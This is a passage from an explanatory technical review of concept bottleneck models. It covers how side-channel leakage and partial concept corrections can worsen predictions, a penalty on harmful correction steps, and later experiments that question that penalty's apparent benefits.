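Some of Espinosa Zarlenga's results also support the original four-step argument. He used the new loss to train an ordinary bottleneck model, with one number per concept, on animal photographs, using nine of the 85 attributes. The model was more accurate than an independent model before corrections, but its accuracy fell as the first corrections were made. One would expect this if each correction erased leaked information that the model was using.

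### Harm from some corrections and from all of them

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether the two conditions make corrections safe. The authors include Espinosa Zarlenga himself and Christopher Banerji, who helped to develop the leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

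$$\eta(S) = \mathcal R_S - \mathcal R_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal R_S$ is the average loss after those corrections and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the average loss before any. The side channel stays fixed throughout. Full harm is the harm from correcting every listed concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some. $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ trains the model for the full case, but a user with 112 attributes to check will probably correct only a few.

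Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its prediction wrong even without leakage. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the model applies this rule to the concepts it detects. If an image contains both concepts but the model detects neither, it correctly predicts 0. Correcting just one of the concepts changes the prediction to 1, which is wrong.

| Concepts given to the label predictor | Predicted label | Correct? |
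|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (as detected) | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0 (first concept corrected) | 1 | No |
| 1, 1 (both corrected) | 0 | Yes |

The scores are yes-or-no answers, there is no side channel, and the label predictor applies the right rule. The model was right at first only because its two mistakes cancelled out. Across many images, correcting only the first concept does harm if the model gets both concepts wrong more often than it gets only the first one wrong. This could happen if blurred photographs tend to mislead both detectors. Training could prevent the harm only by making the label predictor depart from the correct rule. It would be better to correct related concepts together, as Koh and colleagues did with wing colours.

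A side channel can make a prediction wrong even when the user corrects every concept. Suppose a model calculates a knee's grade by adding a bone spur score to a number from the side channel. One knee has a true grade of 1 because of a faint spur. The spur detector misses it and gives a score of 0, but the side channel has learned to add 1 for faint spurs, so the predicted grade is correct. When a radiologist changes the spur score to 1, the prediction rises to 2, because the side channel still adds 1 to make up for the missed spur.

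Localisation is meant to exclude this kind of duplication, but it doesn't exclude all harm. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a model's only concept can raise its average squared error by any chosen amount, even when the model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes.

In the proof, the label is $Y = C + bU$, where $C$ is the known concept, $U$ is a missing one, both are 0 or 1, and $b$ is a large number. The side channel records whether the model's *predicted* concept differs from $U$, and the label predictor combines this with the concept value it is given to infer $U$. Suppose $b = 10$, $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the true label is 1, but the model predicts 0 for the concept. This matches $U$, so the side channel records "same". The label predictor infers that $U$ is 0 and predicts a label of 0, an error of 1. After the user corrects the concept to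 1, the side channel still records "same", so the label predictor infers that $U$ is 1 and predicts 11, an error of 10.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because in its construction corrections make errors larger but not more frequent. The model was already wrong in every case where a correction does damage, so the example would show no harm to accuracy on a task such as naming a species, where an answer is either right or wrong. The example also relies on sufficiency being only approximate. If sufficiency held exactly and the label predictor were the best possible one for fully corrected inputs, correcting every concept could not raise the average loss, because the predictor would have everything that the image and the true concepts reveal about the label.

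Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The theorem makes this caveat more precise and contradicts only the stronger reading that the two conditions are enough. The bigger problem for $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ is partial harm, which it does nothing directly to prevent.

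### Penalising harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each step that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training samples correction steps at random, from the first to the last. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictor, so training cannot reduce the penalty by altering the concept scores.

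In the main experiment, the researchers trained three models on each of 80 sets of 50 bird attributes. These attribute labels describe individual photographs, so they reveal less about the species than the labels in the earlier experiments. The researchers corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198 under ordinary training but lowered it by 0.0019 under training with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$. Even so, 91.2% of the orders passed through a state worse than making no corrections. Adding the step penalty reduced this to 51.4% and cut the largest harm from partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm tended to be greater when the listed attributes explained less of the species label.

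However, the effects are tiny. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers the model's typical probability for the right species by about half a percent of its value. An order counts as harmful if the loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point, so the 91.2% overstates the problem. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts barely improved the loss either, so this model made little use of corrections.

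Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Lower Harm Misleads* and found that the step penalty reduced the largest partial harm in all 80 sets, but the loss was higher in all 80, both before and after corrections. After the researchers adjusted the models' confidence levels, the difference in loss was about 0.005, and nearly all of it was present before any correction. Harm is measured from the uncorrected prediction, so a model can look safer just because that prediction is worse.

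A penalised model can also look safer because it responds less to corrections. When Lai and colleagues held the starting predictions fixed, the penalised model kept only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections, but also only 9.3% of the benefit. They then scaled down the responses of models trained without the penalty, typically to about 13% of their original size. This matched the largest partial harm under the penalty, with a lower loss. Weaker penalties avoided the increase in loss but achieved only 10% to 28% of the reduction in harm.

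One likely reason is that the penalty treats each photograph separately, so it discourages a correction that helps most birds if it hurts a few. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that reduced the average loss.

The same trade-off appeared in breast ultrasound, where the effects were larger. Lai and colleagues compared models trained on the average outcome of the possible corrections with models trained on the worst outcome. From the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced benefit by more each time. On one collection of images, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. The comparisons share data and models, so they are not 21 independent confirmations. The models also detected the concepts poorly, and a separate test on 146 cases was inconclusive. Still, the results are a good reason to report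 benefit alongside harm, since a model that ignored every correction would have no harm and no benefit.

Average accuracy can also rise while some individual corrections do harm. Galliamov and colleagues report that the accuracy of their regularised models rises with each group of concepts corrected, which they take as a sign that the models use concepts properly. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting concepts fixed 60.67% of the errors on bird photographs but changed 9.92% of the predictions that had been right, so roughly 830 birds were put right and 440 made wrong. Steinmann and colleagues apply a stricter standard: a correction is valid only if it doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even a model without leakage can fail this standard, as the example with two cancelling mistakes shows.

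### Facts and definitions

More experiments could settle part of the dispute. Those done so far show that a model can leak information and still benefit from corrections, and that overwriting a leaky score can make a prediction worse. They don't show how often a real user's corrections would do harm, because the researchers took correct values from the datasets and applied them in random or preset orders. It is also unclear whether $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ produces such large gains when the concept labels describe the photograph instead of the species.

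Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable without first defining "interpretable", so he relies on measures the field already uses. One is which inputs have the largest weights in the label predictor. His leaky model and the independent model shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Two independent models that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45, while a leaky model without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. This suggests that his leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent model. But the five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of the 500 side-channel units, which presumably account for most of the rise in accuracy from 48% to 73%.

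He also argues that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This seems wrong, because the model's prediction follows entirely from the concepts it shows, and a user could recalculate it from them, even though they cannot explain the true label. The model without leakage is less accurate, but it is more interpretable if "interpretable" means that a user can trace the whole prediction. The leaky model does at least as well if the word means that the concept scores are accurate and corrections help.

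No experiment can decide between these definitions, but a model can be designed with both in mind. If the model has a side channel that can be switched off, as Havasi and colleagues' does, a radiologist could check whether the named findings alone produce the same grade as the full model.
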